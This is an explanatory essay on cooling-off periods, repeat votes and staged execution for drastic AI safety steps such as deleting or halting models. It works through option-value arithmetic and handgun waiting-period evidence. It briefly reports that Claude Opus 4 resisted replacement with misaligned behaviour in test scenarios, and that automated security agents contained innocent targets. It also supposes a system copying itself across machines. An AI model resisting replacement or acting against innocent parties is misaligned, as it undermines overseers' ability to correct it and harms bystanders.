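# Cooling-off periods and staged execution for irreversible AI safety interventions

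## Which safety decisions are hard to undo, and how they can go wrong

An AI safety intervention is a step that a company, its board or a government takes to reduce the danger from an AI system or the company that builds it. Most are routine, such as tightening a chatbot's filter. A few are drastic, such as deleting a model, halting its training, cutting off users' access to it, or dismissing the head of the company. These steps are hard to undo, and people may take them under pressure and with poor information. Legislatures, nuclear forces and software engineers face similar decisions and have adopted procedural checks for them, including compulsory delays, repeat votes, second signatures and staged execution. People disagree about whether drastic AI safety interventions should require such checks before becoming final, because the checks would also delay interventions that are necessary.

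### Models, weights and the companies that hold them

Frontier AI companies build the largest and most capable AI models. In September 2025, California's SB 53 became the first American law on the safety of these models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the models the law covers as the most advanced and resource-intensive ones. By December 2025, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had published policies for severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

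A model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the model performs well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first and most computationally intensive phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Deploying a model means making it available to the company's staff or to customers. Customers usually reach it over the internet, so the weights stay on machines that the company controls. Some developers instead publish the weights, which they cannot then recall.

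A halt stops a model's training, testing or availability to users but keeps its weights. A company can go further by quarantining the weights, which means locking them away so that nobody can run them without special approval, or by deleting them. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve company policies and for halting development in eight. Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 also called for deleting a model's weights if the company could not guard them to the required standard and no quicker substitute would do.

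### What it takes to reverse each decision

| Decision | Lost at once | What can return, and how fast | What does not return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a model | All use of the model, and all research on it | With a surviving copy, the model itself, as soon as engineers load it. Without one, a similar model after weeks or months of retraining, at a cost that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars | The exact model, if no copy survives |
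| Halting a model | Users' access and the income from it, or progress in training | Access or training, soon after a decision to resume, because the weights are intact | Research time, customers who have moved to a rival, possibly a lead over competitors |
| Removing a leader | The leader's authority and working relationships | The post, within days, if the board and the leader both agree | Trust between them, and staff who have left in the meantime |

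Every row has an entry in the last column, as it would for any decision if every loss counted as irreversible. In one sense every loss is, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, because time runs only one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can't get it back for work. A useful definition has to be narrower. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would require a sacrifice nearly as large as the original loss. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree.

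*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) ranks the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that act on files, databases and accounts, on a five-step scale by how hard they are to undo. The first step is actions with no effect. The second is restorable actions, where the earlier state comes back exactly, and the third is compensable actions, where a further action gets close enough at a known cost. Actions on the fourth step are hard to recover from and need outside help or open-ended effort, and those on the fifth are irreversible. Exact restoration requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that whoever acted can put it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

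The scale is for software, but its conditions also apply to the decisions in the table. Deletion without a backup destroys the record of the earlier state. A halt preserves the record, but customers notice the halt and act on it, and a contract they have signed with a rival stays in force after the halt ends. A board cannot reinstate a dismissed leader without the leader's agreement.

Undoing a decision can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring a saved copy wiped out a colleague's later edits whenever there were any. A board that reinstates a leader faces a similar problem if a successor is already at work. It also isn't obvious where on the scale a given action belongs. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their own draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved up, towards irreversible.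 If a rule slowed only irreversible interventions, someone would have to decide which ones qualify, and people could dispute the answer.

Whether deleting a model can be undone, and whether it removes the danger, depends mostly on who still holds copies of the weights. Quarantine keeps a copy, so it works like what Sunstein, borrowing from finance, calls an option, in which people accept a burden now to stay flexible until they know more. Here the burden is storage and the risk that somebody steals the weights. Anthropic judged it worth accepting for ordinary retirements. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it undertook to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company, and called this a low-cost step. It also listed drawbacks of retiring a model, including the loss to users who value it and to researchers who want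 to study it and, most speculatively, possible harm to the model itself. If that last worry has substance, deletion comes closer to Sunstein's other kind of irreversible harm, the loss of something distinctive that money does not measure well, such as a species. If outsiders already hold the weights, a company that deletes its own copy loses the model without removing the danger.

The harm from a halt is harder to estimate because it depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that one developer's pause could make the world less safe. If the others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, though that does not make it wrong. The company still commits to delaying a model that could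 automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and for as long as it believes its lead is significant. On that view, a lead gives a company time to work on safety, and a halt over a danger that turns out not to exist wastes that time.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm here is an intervention against a danger that was not real, or not serious enough to justify it. A missed alarm is a failure to intervene in time against a danger that did justify intervention. Bengio and colleagues describe these two errors as an "evidence dilemma" for governments: AI abilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

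Any rule that can block or delay a mistaken intervention can also block or delay a correct one. As a hypothetical example, say one executive can order a halt alone, and would do so in 90 of 100 cases of real danger and 20 of 100 cases without danger. If a second executive, equally accurate and judging independently, must also agree, unwarranted halts fall from 20 to 4 in 100. But warranted halts also fall, from 90 to 81, so missed dangers rise from 10 to 19. Real colleagues who have read the same memo will agree more often than this, so requiring a second signature reduces both kinds of halt by less.

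A delay gives evidence time to arrive, but it also gives the danger time to grow. A late halt can still prevent some of a harm that builds gradually, but none of a harm that happens in a single step, such as the theft of a model's weights. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyzes the single-step case for AI agents in finance. It assumes that nothing an overseer does while the system is running changes how likely the irreversible event is at any moment. Under that assumption, a halt helps only if it comes before the event, and extra monitoring cannot replace a delay built in beforehand. This is a good argument for delaying an irreversible act, and an equally good one against delaying a halt meant to prevent such an act.

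Caution alone does not settle which error to prefer. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects that universal precaution, applied consistently, would rule out both action and inaction, because there are risks on every side. Someone who wants to be careful with AI may want to avoid letting a dangerous model run or to avoid destroying a valuable one.

A better-aimed rule can catch more harmful actions without many more interruptions, though. Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents to count how often different rules would have made the agent stop and ask a person for approval. A rule that reacted only to severe-looking actions would have interrupted the harmless runs 1,087 times and caught 9 of the 29 attack actions that they could trace. A broader rule, based on whether an action changed anything, would have caught 18 but interrupted the harmless runs 1,895 times. Adding a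 check on agents that had read data and were about to send something out caught all 29, with nine more interruptions. All eleven extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result is narrower than it looks.

### Four brakes

Constitutional designers have long feared hasty decisions. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule describes a persistent worry that lawmakers will act out of passion or prejudice, and treats the second opinion as a leading precaution against it. Four precautions matter most for AI safety interventions, and each addresses a different problem.

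A cooling-off period is a fixed time that must pass between deciding on an act and carrying it out, during which the deciders can cancel it. It is mainly meant to prevent decisions made in passion. A second vote requires the same body or another one to approve the decision again after an interval, when better information may be available. A two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out an act alone, which guards against a rogue or mistaken individual. In staged execution, the people responsible carry out a decision in steps, starting with the easiest to undo and ending with the irreversible one, and check for unnoticed mistakes between steps.

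Two other tools ease the choice between waiting and acting. An interim measure is a reversible step that contains the danger while the final decision is pending. METR quotes examples from Anthropic's 2025 policy: blocking some of a model's responses, switching to a less capable model for one subject, or moving the weights to an isolated network. A sunset is a date on which an emergency measure lapses unless someone approves it again.

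All of these have drawbacks. Vermeule's *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (2011), whose examples include second legislative chambers and judicial review, says that people sometimes seek a second opinion when they should not. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* quotes James Madison's admission that a second chamber may be "injurious as well as beneficial", and adds that a body may do its work less carefully if it knows another will check it. Similarly, a board that expects to vote twice might not think carefully until the second vote.

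### The case for brakes and the case against

Supporters of cooling-off periods and staged execution fear panic and capture. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) draws on experimental studies involving electric shocks and arsenic to argue that when a danger stirs strong emotion, people's concern barely changes even if the probability of harm changes a great deal. A frightened board could then treat a remote risk much like an imminent one. Capture happens when someone with another aim, such as a boardroom faction or a government with a grudge, uses a safety procedure to achieve it. Supporters can also point to OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Another example is the US government's order against two Claude models in June 2026, which drew criticism from both advocates and opponents of AI regulation, according to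 *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (Reuters, 2026).

Opponents of cooling-off periods for halts fear that nobody will ever manage to stop a dangerous system. The people who decide on a halt lose money and standing by it, so a company is already under internal pressure not to stop. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment and now expect the company to do little that would get in the way of its business. The rewritten policy does make it harder to go ahead in one case, since the board and a separate oversight trust must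 both approve if the case for proceeding leans heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway. A cooling-off period for halts would instead make it harder to stop, and anyone who wanted to keep a dangerous model running would have every reason to use it.

Much of the disagreement over cooling-off periods depends on whether the danger can be contained during the delay. A company can quarantine a model's weights for thirty days before deleting them and lose little by waiting, provided that nobody steals them. A thirty-day wait before halting a model leaves it running. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic describes, its Claude Opus 4 model turned to what the company calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it faced replacement and had no milder way to resist. A board that gives a leader thirty days' notice of dismissal leaves them in charge for a month, with time to organise,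 unless it suspends them first.

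## When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose a board believes one of its company's models is dangerous and is considering deleting the weights, with no backup. It can delete them today, or it can wait t days and delete them then unless it has learned by then that the alarm was false. Six quantities determine which policy leads to smaller losses on average.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
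|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the danger is real | 0.7 |
| L | Loss from carrying out the irreversible act by mistake | 100 |
| q(t) | If the act would be a mistake, chance that t days of waiting expose it | 0.5 after 7 days |
| h | Harm per day of not acting, if the danger is real | 10 |
| r(t) | If the act is justified, chance that t days of waiting wrongly kill it | 0 |
| M | Harm that follows when waiting kills a justified act | Not needed while r is 0 |

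Losses and harms need a common unit, such as millions of dollars, which is already a stretch when the harm is to people.

Suppose the board deletes the model at once. If the danger was real, that was the right decision. The company would lose the model under either policy, so that loss drops out of the comparison. If the alarm was false, the company loses L for nothing. The average loss to count against deleting at once is therefore (1 − p) · L.

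Now suppose the board waits t days. If the alarm was false, the delay exposes the mistake with probability q(t), and the board keeps the model. Otherwise it deletes the model and loses L, so the expected loss from a false alarm is (1 − p) · (1 − q(t)) · L. If the danger was real, the harm during the delay comes to h · t. With probability r(t), the deletion never happens, because somebody uses the time to lobby the directors or because their attention moves elsewhere. This adds a loss of M, which is the harm that follows less whatever the company saves by keeping its model. The expected loss from a real danger is therefore p · (h · t + r(t) · M).

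Subtracting one policy's cost from the other's leaves a short condition. Waiting pays if

(1 − p) · q(t) · L > p · (h · t + r(t) · M)

The left side is the average loss that the delay prevents, and the right side is the average harm that it lets through. If deletion would stop only part of the danger because outsiders hold copies, then h and M should include only that part, since the rest of the harm happens whatever the board does.

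### A worked example

With the values in the table, waiting a week has an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 and an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 × 7 = 49, so the board should delete today. Better investigators would not change that, because even if they were certain to expose a false alarm within the week, the expected gain would be only 30.

Now suppose the board takes an interim measure, such as locking the weights away, that removes 95% of the daily harm. The harm falls from 10 a day to 0.5, so the expected harm from waiting a week is 0.7 × 0.5 × 7 = 2.45. The gain from waiting is still 15, so the board should wait. The evidence against the model is as strong as before, but the interim measure limits the harm while the board learns more.

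Waiting is better by a wide margin. It would still be better than immediate deletion if the interim measure removed only a little over 69% of the daily harm, or if the measure caused losses of up to 12.55 over the week, beyond those that deletion would have caused anyway.

The effect of interim containment on disagreements within a board may matter more. Without containment, waiting is the better choice only for a director who puts the chance of real danger below about 42%. Containment raises that threshold to about 93%. Two directors who put the chance at 30% and 90% would therefore disagree about deleting the model today if it were not contained, but both should vote to wait if it were.

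The result does not hold if the containment is weak, the delay yields little information, or the delay gives opponents time to block a justified action.

| Variation on the example | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim measure | 15 | 49 | Act now |
| Interim measure removes 95% of daily harm | 15 | 2.45 | Wait |
| Interim measure removes only 50% | 15 | 24.5 | Act now |
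| 95% removed, but q is only 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.45 | Act now |
| 95% removed, but r is 0.04 and M is 500 | 15 | 16.45 | Act now |
| No interim measure, but q reaches 0.5 in one day | 15 | 7 | Wait |

Waiting was ahead by 12.55, but in the fifth row a 4% chance of losing the argument during the week adds an expected loss of 14, which puts waiting slightly behind.

 

An interim measure can make the board less likely to carry out the intervention, because a contained danger looks less urgent. The board can guard against this by having the intervention proceed when the waiting period ends unless someone shows that the alarm was false.

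By the same arithmetic, waiting another day is worthwhile if it adds enough to the chance of exposing a mistake. In the example, assuming the delay can't prevent a justified act, a day has to add about 23 percentage points if the danger is uncontained, but only about 1.2 points if the interim measure is working. The wait should therefore end when the investigation stops turning up useful evidence, which may be well before or after a round number of days.

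### Why the value comes from learning

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general form of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein recounts, they imagined authorities choosing whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities cannot yet judge the costs and benefits, it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information, because once the forest is logged, they can no longer choose to preserve it.

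In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are not averse to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the extra value as a difference between two averages. Let A be the future benefit of preserving the forest and B the future benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. Then

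option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what planners get on average if they learn the truth and then choose the better course. The second is what they get if they must choose now, on the averages alone. The difference is never negative. It is zero if they learn nothing, and also if nothing they could learn would change their choice.

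Business investment has the same structure. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the option to wait adds $86 even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

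But Pindyck's firm should build at once if the factory cost less than $642, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. A firm that expects a competitor to take the market may not be able to wait. Bernanke (1980) states the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

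Pindyck later developed the theory with Avinash Dixit in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher shows that their model and the one about forests are formally equivalent, and concludes that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting. For a board that would otherwise delete its model at once, the option value is (1 − p) · q(t) · L, which is zero when q(t) is zero, however large L is. Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to delay a step, and a board that would delete the model whatever its investigators reported gains nothing by waiting for them.

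### What a delay can teach

Waiting alone may reveal little about an AI system. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes learning in a laboratory, which continues while the technology is off the market, from learning that requires real use. If harms become apparent only in use, delaying adoption does not reduce a regulator's uncertainty.

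Gans's model has two periods, and a regulator can withdraw the technology after the first. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. Using it in the first period then loses 0.2 on average. But full use reveals whether the system is harmful, so the regulator can withdraw a harmful system and keep a safe one, for an average gain of 0.6 in the second period. Trying the system is therefore better than waiting, despite the expected loss at first. If the regulator could not withdraw it, caution would again be the better choice.

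Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns as time passes, and find that gradual adoption is best. Regulators do not know which assumption fits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove that a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee whichever way the company learns. In their model, a company can never scale back down. For an AI system already in use, the equivalent interim measure would be to stop adding users or abilities while keeping the existing ones. This preserves the evidence that comes from use, but it does not reduce the current daily harm.

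Interim measures can also prevent learning. If a company restricts access to a model so tightly that its own researchers cannot test it, h falls but so does q, and the board may know no more at the end of the wait than at the start. Someone still needs guarded access to run the tests that could clear the model.

What people learn during a pause in development may also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early to do safety research with pausing later for the same length of time. An early pause provides protection over more of the development that follows. A later one leaves the earlier hazards unaddressed, but it may be more productive, because stronger models help with the research and less of the knowledge goes out of date before people need it. If research is equally productive at any time and its results carry over fully to later models, pausing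 early is best. The answer is less clear in a variant where half of the knowledge survives each unit gain in capability.

### Inaction can be irreversible too

The forest example is a little too simple, because a forest left standing for another year is still there and waiting preserves every option. A dangerous model left running for that year may do something irreversible. Sunstein makes the same objection about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but delay also changes the atmosphere permanently. He writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Waiting to learn more makes sense only if they lose very little by it.

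Option value can therefore support early action. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size should buy an "option" to prevent it later. His example, from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, is a modest cut in emissions now, which would make it cheaper to stop warming later if it proved severe. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a small climate model of the choice between waiting and acting early. In that model, the benefit of waiting is proportional to how much the new information reduces uncertainty, and a large enough penalty for irreversible emissions outweighs it. It adds that the penalty is usually the larger of the two in realistic climate studies.

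The inequality already accounts for this objection, since permanent harm from inaction enters through h and M, just as the permanent loss from a mistaken act enters through L. A better reply is that the company can usually take an interim measure instead of choosing between the final act and doing nothing. It can then still delete the model next week or restore it. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the same idea in law as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

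Switching a model off and keeping its weights comes much closer to preserving the status quo than leaving it online while a committee deliberates, because an online model keeps acting and people keep building things that depend on it. The theory of option value therefore supports both halting a model quickly and waiting before deleting it.

However, some interim measures do permanent damage themselves, as when customers leave during a halt and never return. In other cases, no suitable measure exists. If thieves have already copied a model's weights, for example, its developer has no easy way to limit the danger, so waiting has to be justified on the original numbers.

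### Harm that grows, and harm that comes in minutes

The term h · t assumes the same harm every day. If the harm instead started at 10 on the first day and doubled daily, as it might if a system were copying itself onto new machines, the total over a week would be 1,270 rather than 70. An interim measure that removed 95% of each day's harm would still leave 63.5. The cost of waiting would then be about 44 against a gain of 15, so the measure that was enough to justify waiting under constant harm would no longer be enough.

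Reducing a growing harm without stopping its growth only delays the damage. After a little more than four doublings, the remaining 5% is as large as the original daily harm. In this example, waiting five days could still be worthwhile but waiting six could not, even if half of all false alarms were discovered by then. An interim measure against such a danger has to stop the growth, for instance by cutting the system's access to other machines, and its effect on today's damage matters much less.

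Other harms happen all at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives the chance of at least one such event over a period T as 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the rate at which the events occur. If the danger is real, the rate is 1% a day and the loss is 1,000, the expected harm from waiting a week is about 68, close to the 70 from the steady 10 a day in the example. The inequality therefore still applies, but h now stands for risk instead of visible damage, and the board may see no damage at all for six days. In the paper's model, closer monitoring does not change λ, so an interim measure has to make the event less likely by removing the system's access or its power to act.

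Speed is a separate problem. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites security companies that recorded attackers moving from one computer to another in 27 seconds and handing over access in 22 seconds. No process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act can finish in that time. If most of the harm happens before a committee can meet, its choice between acting and waiting hardly matters, so it has to decide beforehand which interim measures someone on duty, or a machine, may take without asking.

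The evidence on automatic containment is mixed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated responses to 73 attack cases from a two-day run. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 cases, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When an AI model could isolate accounts and machines on its own, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defenders contained only 17 cases. The model had dismissed some real attacks as harmless, and two of its sixteen daily containment actions hit innocent targets. An obvious remedy is to let the model contain threats but not close cases, though the simulation did not test this.

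*OpenSec* (2026) measured the same weakness in models from 2025. GPT-5.2 took its first containment action 27% of the way through an incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and had the lowest false-positive rate of the models, which was still 45%. When they acted, all of the models found the real threat, but they also contained innocent targets. Newer models may show more restraint, but error rates like these are tolerable only for steps that someone can reverse within the hour, and they are a strong reason not to let automated systems take irreversible steps.

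### Working with numbers nobody has

For AI, L is the easiest of the six quantities to estimate, at least for deletion, because companies know roughly what a model cost to train. The daily harm h can be measured for some ordinary misuse but only guessed for anything new. Nobody has a long enough record of past alarms to give p or q as frequencies. The chance r depends on the politics of a particular board, and M may involve events that have never happened. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, acknowledges the same problem for climate catastrophes, where analysts may not even know the probabilities, but argues that waiting can still help if it reveals them.

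Rough magnitudes are often enough. Dividing the inequality through gives another form of it, in which waiting pays if

q(t) · L / (h · t + r(t) · M) > p / (1 − p)

The right side is the odds that the danger is real. Suppose a model would cost $200 million to replace, a week of tests has a 10% chance of exposing a false alarm, and the locked-up weights carry an expected harm of $1 million over that week if the danger is real. The left side is then 20, so waiting is worthwhile for anyone less than about 95% sure that the danger is real. If the harm is ten times the estimate, that threshold falls to about 67%.

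A possible catastrophe can reverse this conclusion. Suppose that, if the danger is real, the locked-up weights have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage over the same week. The expected harm is then a billion dollars, and waiting is worthwhile only if the board puts p, the probability that the danger is real, below about 2%. The cost of the model and the quality of the tests are the same in both cases. The results differ because of the assumptions about how reliable the containment is and how bad the worst outcome would be, so a board would do better to spend its first hours on those questions than on refining p.

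The OECD chapter describes a similar lesson from Costa Rica. A study of tropical forests there found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the forests' ordinary value correctly.

A halt, unlike a deletion, is usually not worth delaying. Because the weights survive, a mistaken halt usually does much less damage than a mistaken deletion. If a short halt costs $5 million, a delay with an even chance of exposing a false alarm would save at most $2.5 million on average, and only if the danger was not real. A few days of serious harm would easily exceed that. The exception is a halt that lasts so long, or comes at such a bad moment, that the company cannot recover from it.

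## Mandatory delays: how cooling-off periods work and what they achieve

A company that can contain a dangerous model can usually wait safely before deleting it. A rule requiring this wait has to specify how long it lasts, what starts the clock, who must be told, what people may do in the meantime, who can cancel the deletion or waive the delay, and what happens at the end if nobody does anything.

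### The parts of a cooling-off period

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experimental study of how people make formal rules, describes waiting periods as putting time between a choice and the action. It adds that the term "cooling-off period" also covers laws that let consumers undo a large purchase afterwards. Only a delay before the act helps with irreversible decisions, because someone who regrets a deletion cannot undo it if no copy survives.

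Existing delays put the parts together in different ways.

| Delay | What starts the clock | What happens meanwhile | Who can end it early | If nobody does anything more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun waiting period in some US states | A buyer starts a purchase | The dealer keeps the gun | The buyer, by backing out | The buyer collects the gun |
| Three-day right to cancel certain US consumer contracts | The buyer signs | The buyer can reconsider | The buyer, by cancelling | The sale stands |
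| 80-day strike injunction under the US Taft-Hartley Act | A court grants the injunction | Work continues and the two sides negotiate | The two sides, by settling | The injunction ends and the union may strike |
| China's stock market circuit breaker of January 2016 | An index moves 5% from its previous close | Nobody can trade | Nobody | Trading resumes after 15 minutes |

A cooling-off period can start automatically or when someone decides to start it. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the president must first conclude that a strike or lockout would endanger national health or safety, as the Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023) explains. A board of inquiry then reports on the dispute, after which the Attorney General can ask a court for the injunction that starts the 80-day period. Presidents can also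 decline to begin this process, as Bill Clinton did during a 15-day strike at the delivery company UPS in 1997. He said that the law required severe damage to the country, but LeRoy and Johnson, in *Death by Lethal Injunction*, attribute his decision to the strikers' popularity. An automatic trigger avoids this kind of politics, but everyone can anticipate it.

Whether people use a right to cancel can depend on who tells them about it. American businesses that sell door to door must give buyers written notice that they have three days to cancel, even though the businesses lose money when buyers do. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses under such rules. Among those that gave only the written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told buyers about the right in person. An AI company would have the same problem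 if the executive who proposed a deletion were also responsible for reminding directors that they could cancel it.

Whether anyone should be able to waive the delay depends on its purpose. The Brady Act, a federal gun law that took effect in 1994, gave local police five days to check a handgun buyer's background. When an instant check replaced that system in November 1998, many states dropped their waiting periods (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017, *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*). That makes sense if the delay exists to allow time for an inquiry. A delay meant to let anger or panic fade has to run its full length even if the inquiry takes a minute, and it does little good if panicking people can waive it by the same vote that started it. A company could let only a separate body waive the delay, and let staff on duty tighten the AI system's containment at any time without approval.

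### What happens when nobody acts

The outcome of a cooling-off period can depend on what happens if the board takes no action. Suppose six directors vote four to two to delete a model in thirty days, and any new motion needs four votes. During the month, one supporter develops doubts, which leaves the board split three to three. If the deletion goes ahead unless the board cancels it, the motion to cancel fails and engineers delete the model. If the deletion lapses unless the board confirms it, the motion to confirm fails and the model survives. The outcomes are the same if the board is too distracted to meet.

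According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, a gun sale by a licensed dealer in the United States can proceed by default if the FBI has not finished the buyer's background check after three business days. A slow check can therefore allow a sale to a buyer who has not been cleared.

An Australian experiment compared the two defaults. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, Harrison reports that people who had a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they would have considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. In The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016), Harrison attributes this to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are even when changing them is easy. The Consumer Action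 Law Centre, which commissioned the experiment, cites it in recommending opt-in rules in *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016). The effect on a board may be smaller, because directors have more at stake than shoppers and have staff to remind them of deadlines.

A right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers might be offering better deals because buyers can back out, but that the rule might also do no good. Similarly, an executive at an AI company might prepare a stronger case for deletion, or drop a weak one, knowing that others will have a week to examine it.

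The right default for a deletion depends on what happens to the model if the decision lapses. In the earlier worked example, the board locks up the model and waits a week before deleting it. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the board is too divided or distracted to decide anything when the week ends.

If the deletion goes ahead unless the board cancels it, some mistaken deletions happen even after investigators have exposed the mistake, and the expected gain from waiting falls from 15 to 10.5. If the deletion goes ahead only when the board confirms it, some harmless models that the tests failed to clear also survive because the board is inattentive, so the gain rises to 19.5. But 30% of justified deletions then fail too. The confirmation rule is better only if the harm from each such failure is less than about 43.

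In the example, a dangerous model does 0.5 of harm a day while it is locked up, so the total takes 86 days to reach 43. The confirmation rule is better if the model stays locked up after the decision lapses and someone reopens the question within about three months. If the lock comes off when the decision lapses, the model goes back to doing 10 of harm a day, and the total passes 43 in less than five days. Deletion by default guards against a board losing interest in a contained danger, but a company could get much of the same protection by keeping the lock in place until the board votes to remove it.

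### Handgun waiting periods

The best-known evidence that a short delay prevents rash acts comes from American gun laws. Luca and colleagues recorded every change in state handgun waiting periods, which typically last two to seven days, from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes elsewhere over the same years. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7–11%.

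States choose their own gun laws, so the ones that adopt waiting periods may differ in other ways. The Brady Act provided a partial test because it imposed a wait on 19 states that would not otherwise have had one at the time. Luca and colleagues again found 17% fewer gun homicides when they used only the years 1990 to 1998, along with 6% fewer gun suicides. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that few would-be killers switched weapons. But the Act also introduced background checks, and the researchers could separate the two effects only statistically. They acknowledge that they could not control for every change within a state, such as changes in policing tactics and drug use. The crime researcher Phil Cook rated the science behind waiting periods "a B or B-plus" in Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*.

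A later analysis is much less favourable. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they began. It estimates that gun homicide rates with waiting periods were 0.99 times what they would have been without them, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. That interval excludes a 17% reduction, which would be a ratio of 0.83. For all gun deaths, the estimated ratio was 0.95, with an 86% probability that waiting periods reduced deaths at all.

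The studies also disagree about which deaths a delay prevents. In the 2017 study, the homicide result was more robust, while the suicide result did not hold when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* summarizes the research in nearly the opposite way, saying that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that evidence they reduce homicides is limited. A delay of a few days probably saves some lives, but 17% looks like a high estimate.

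Even the high estimate would support only some of the delays proposed for AI. A handgun waiting period postpones access to something dangerous, and most buyers lose little by waiting. A delay before deleting a locked-up model is similar. But a delay before halting a model prolongs everyone's exposure to the danger.

### Pauses in bargaining

Many experiments on how a pause affects decisions use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers anyway, and brain-imaging studies link those rejections to anger and disgust.

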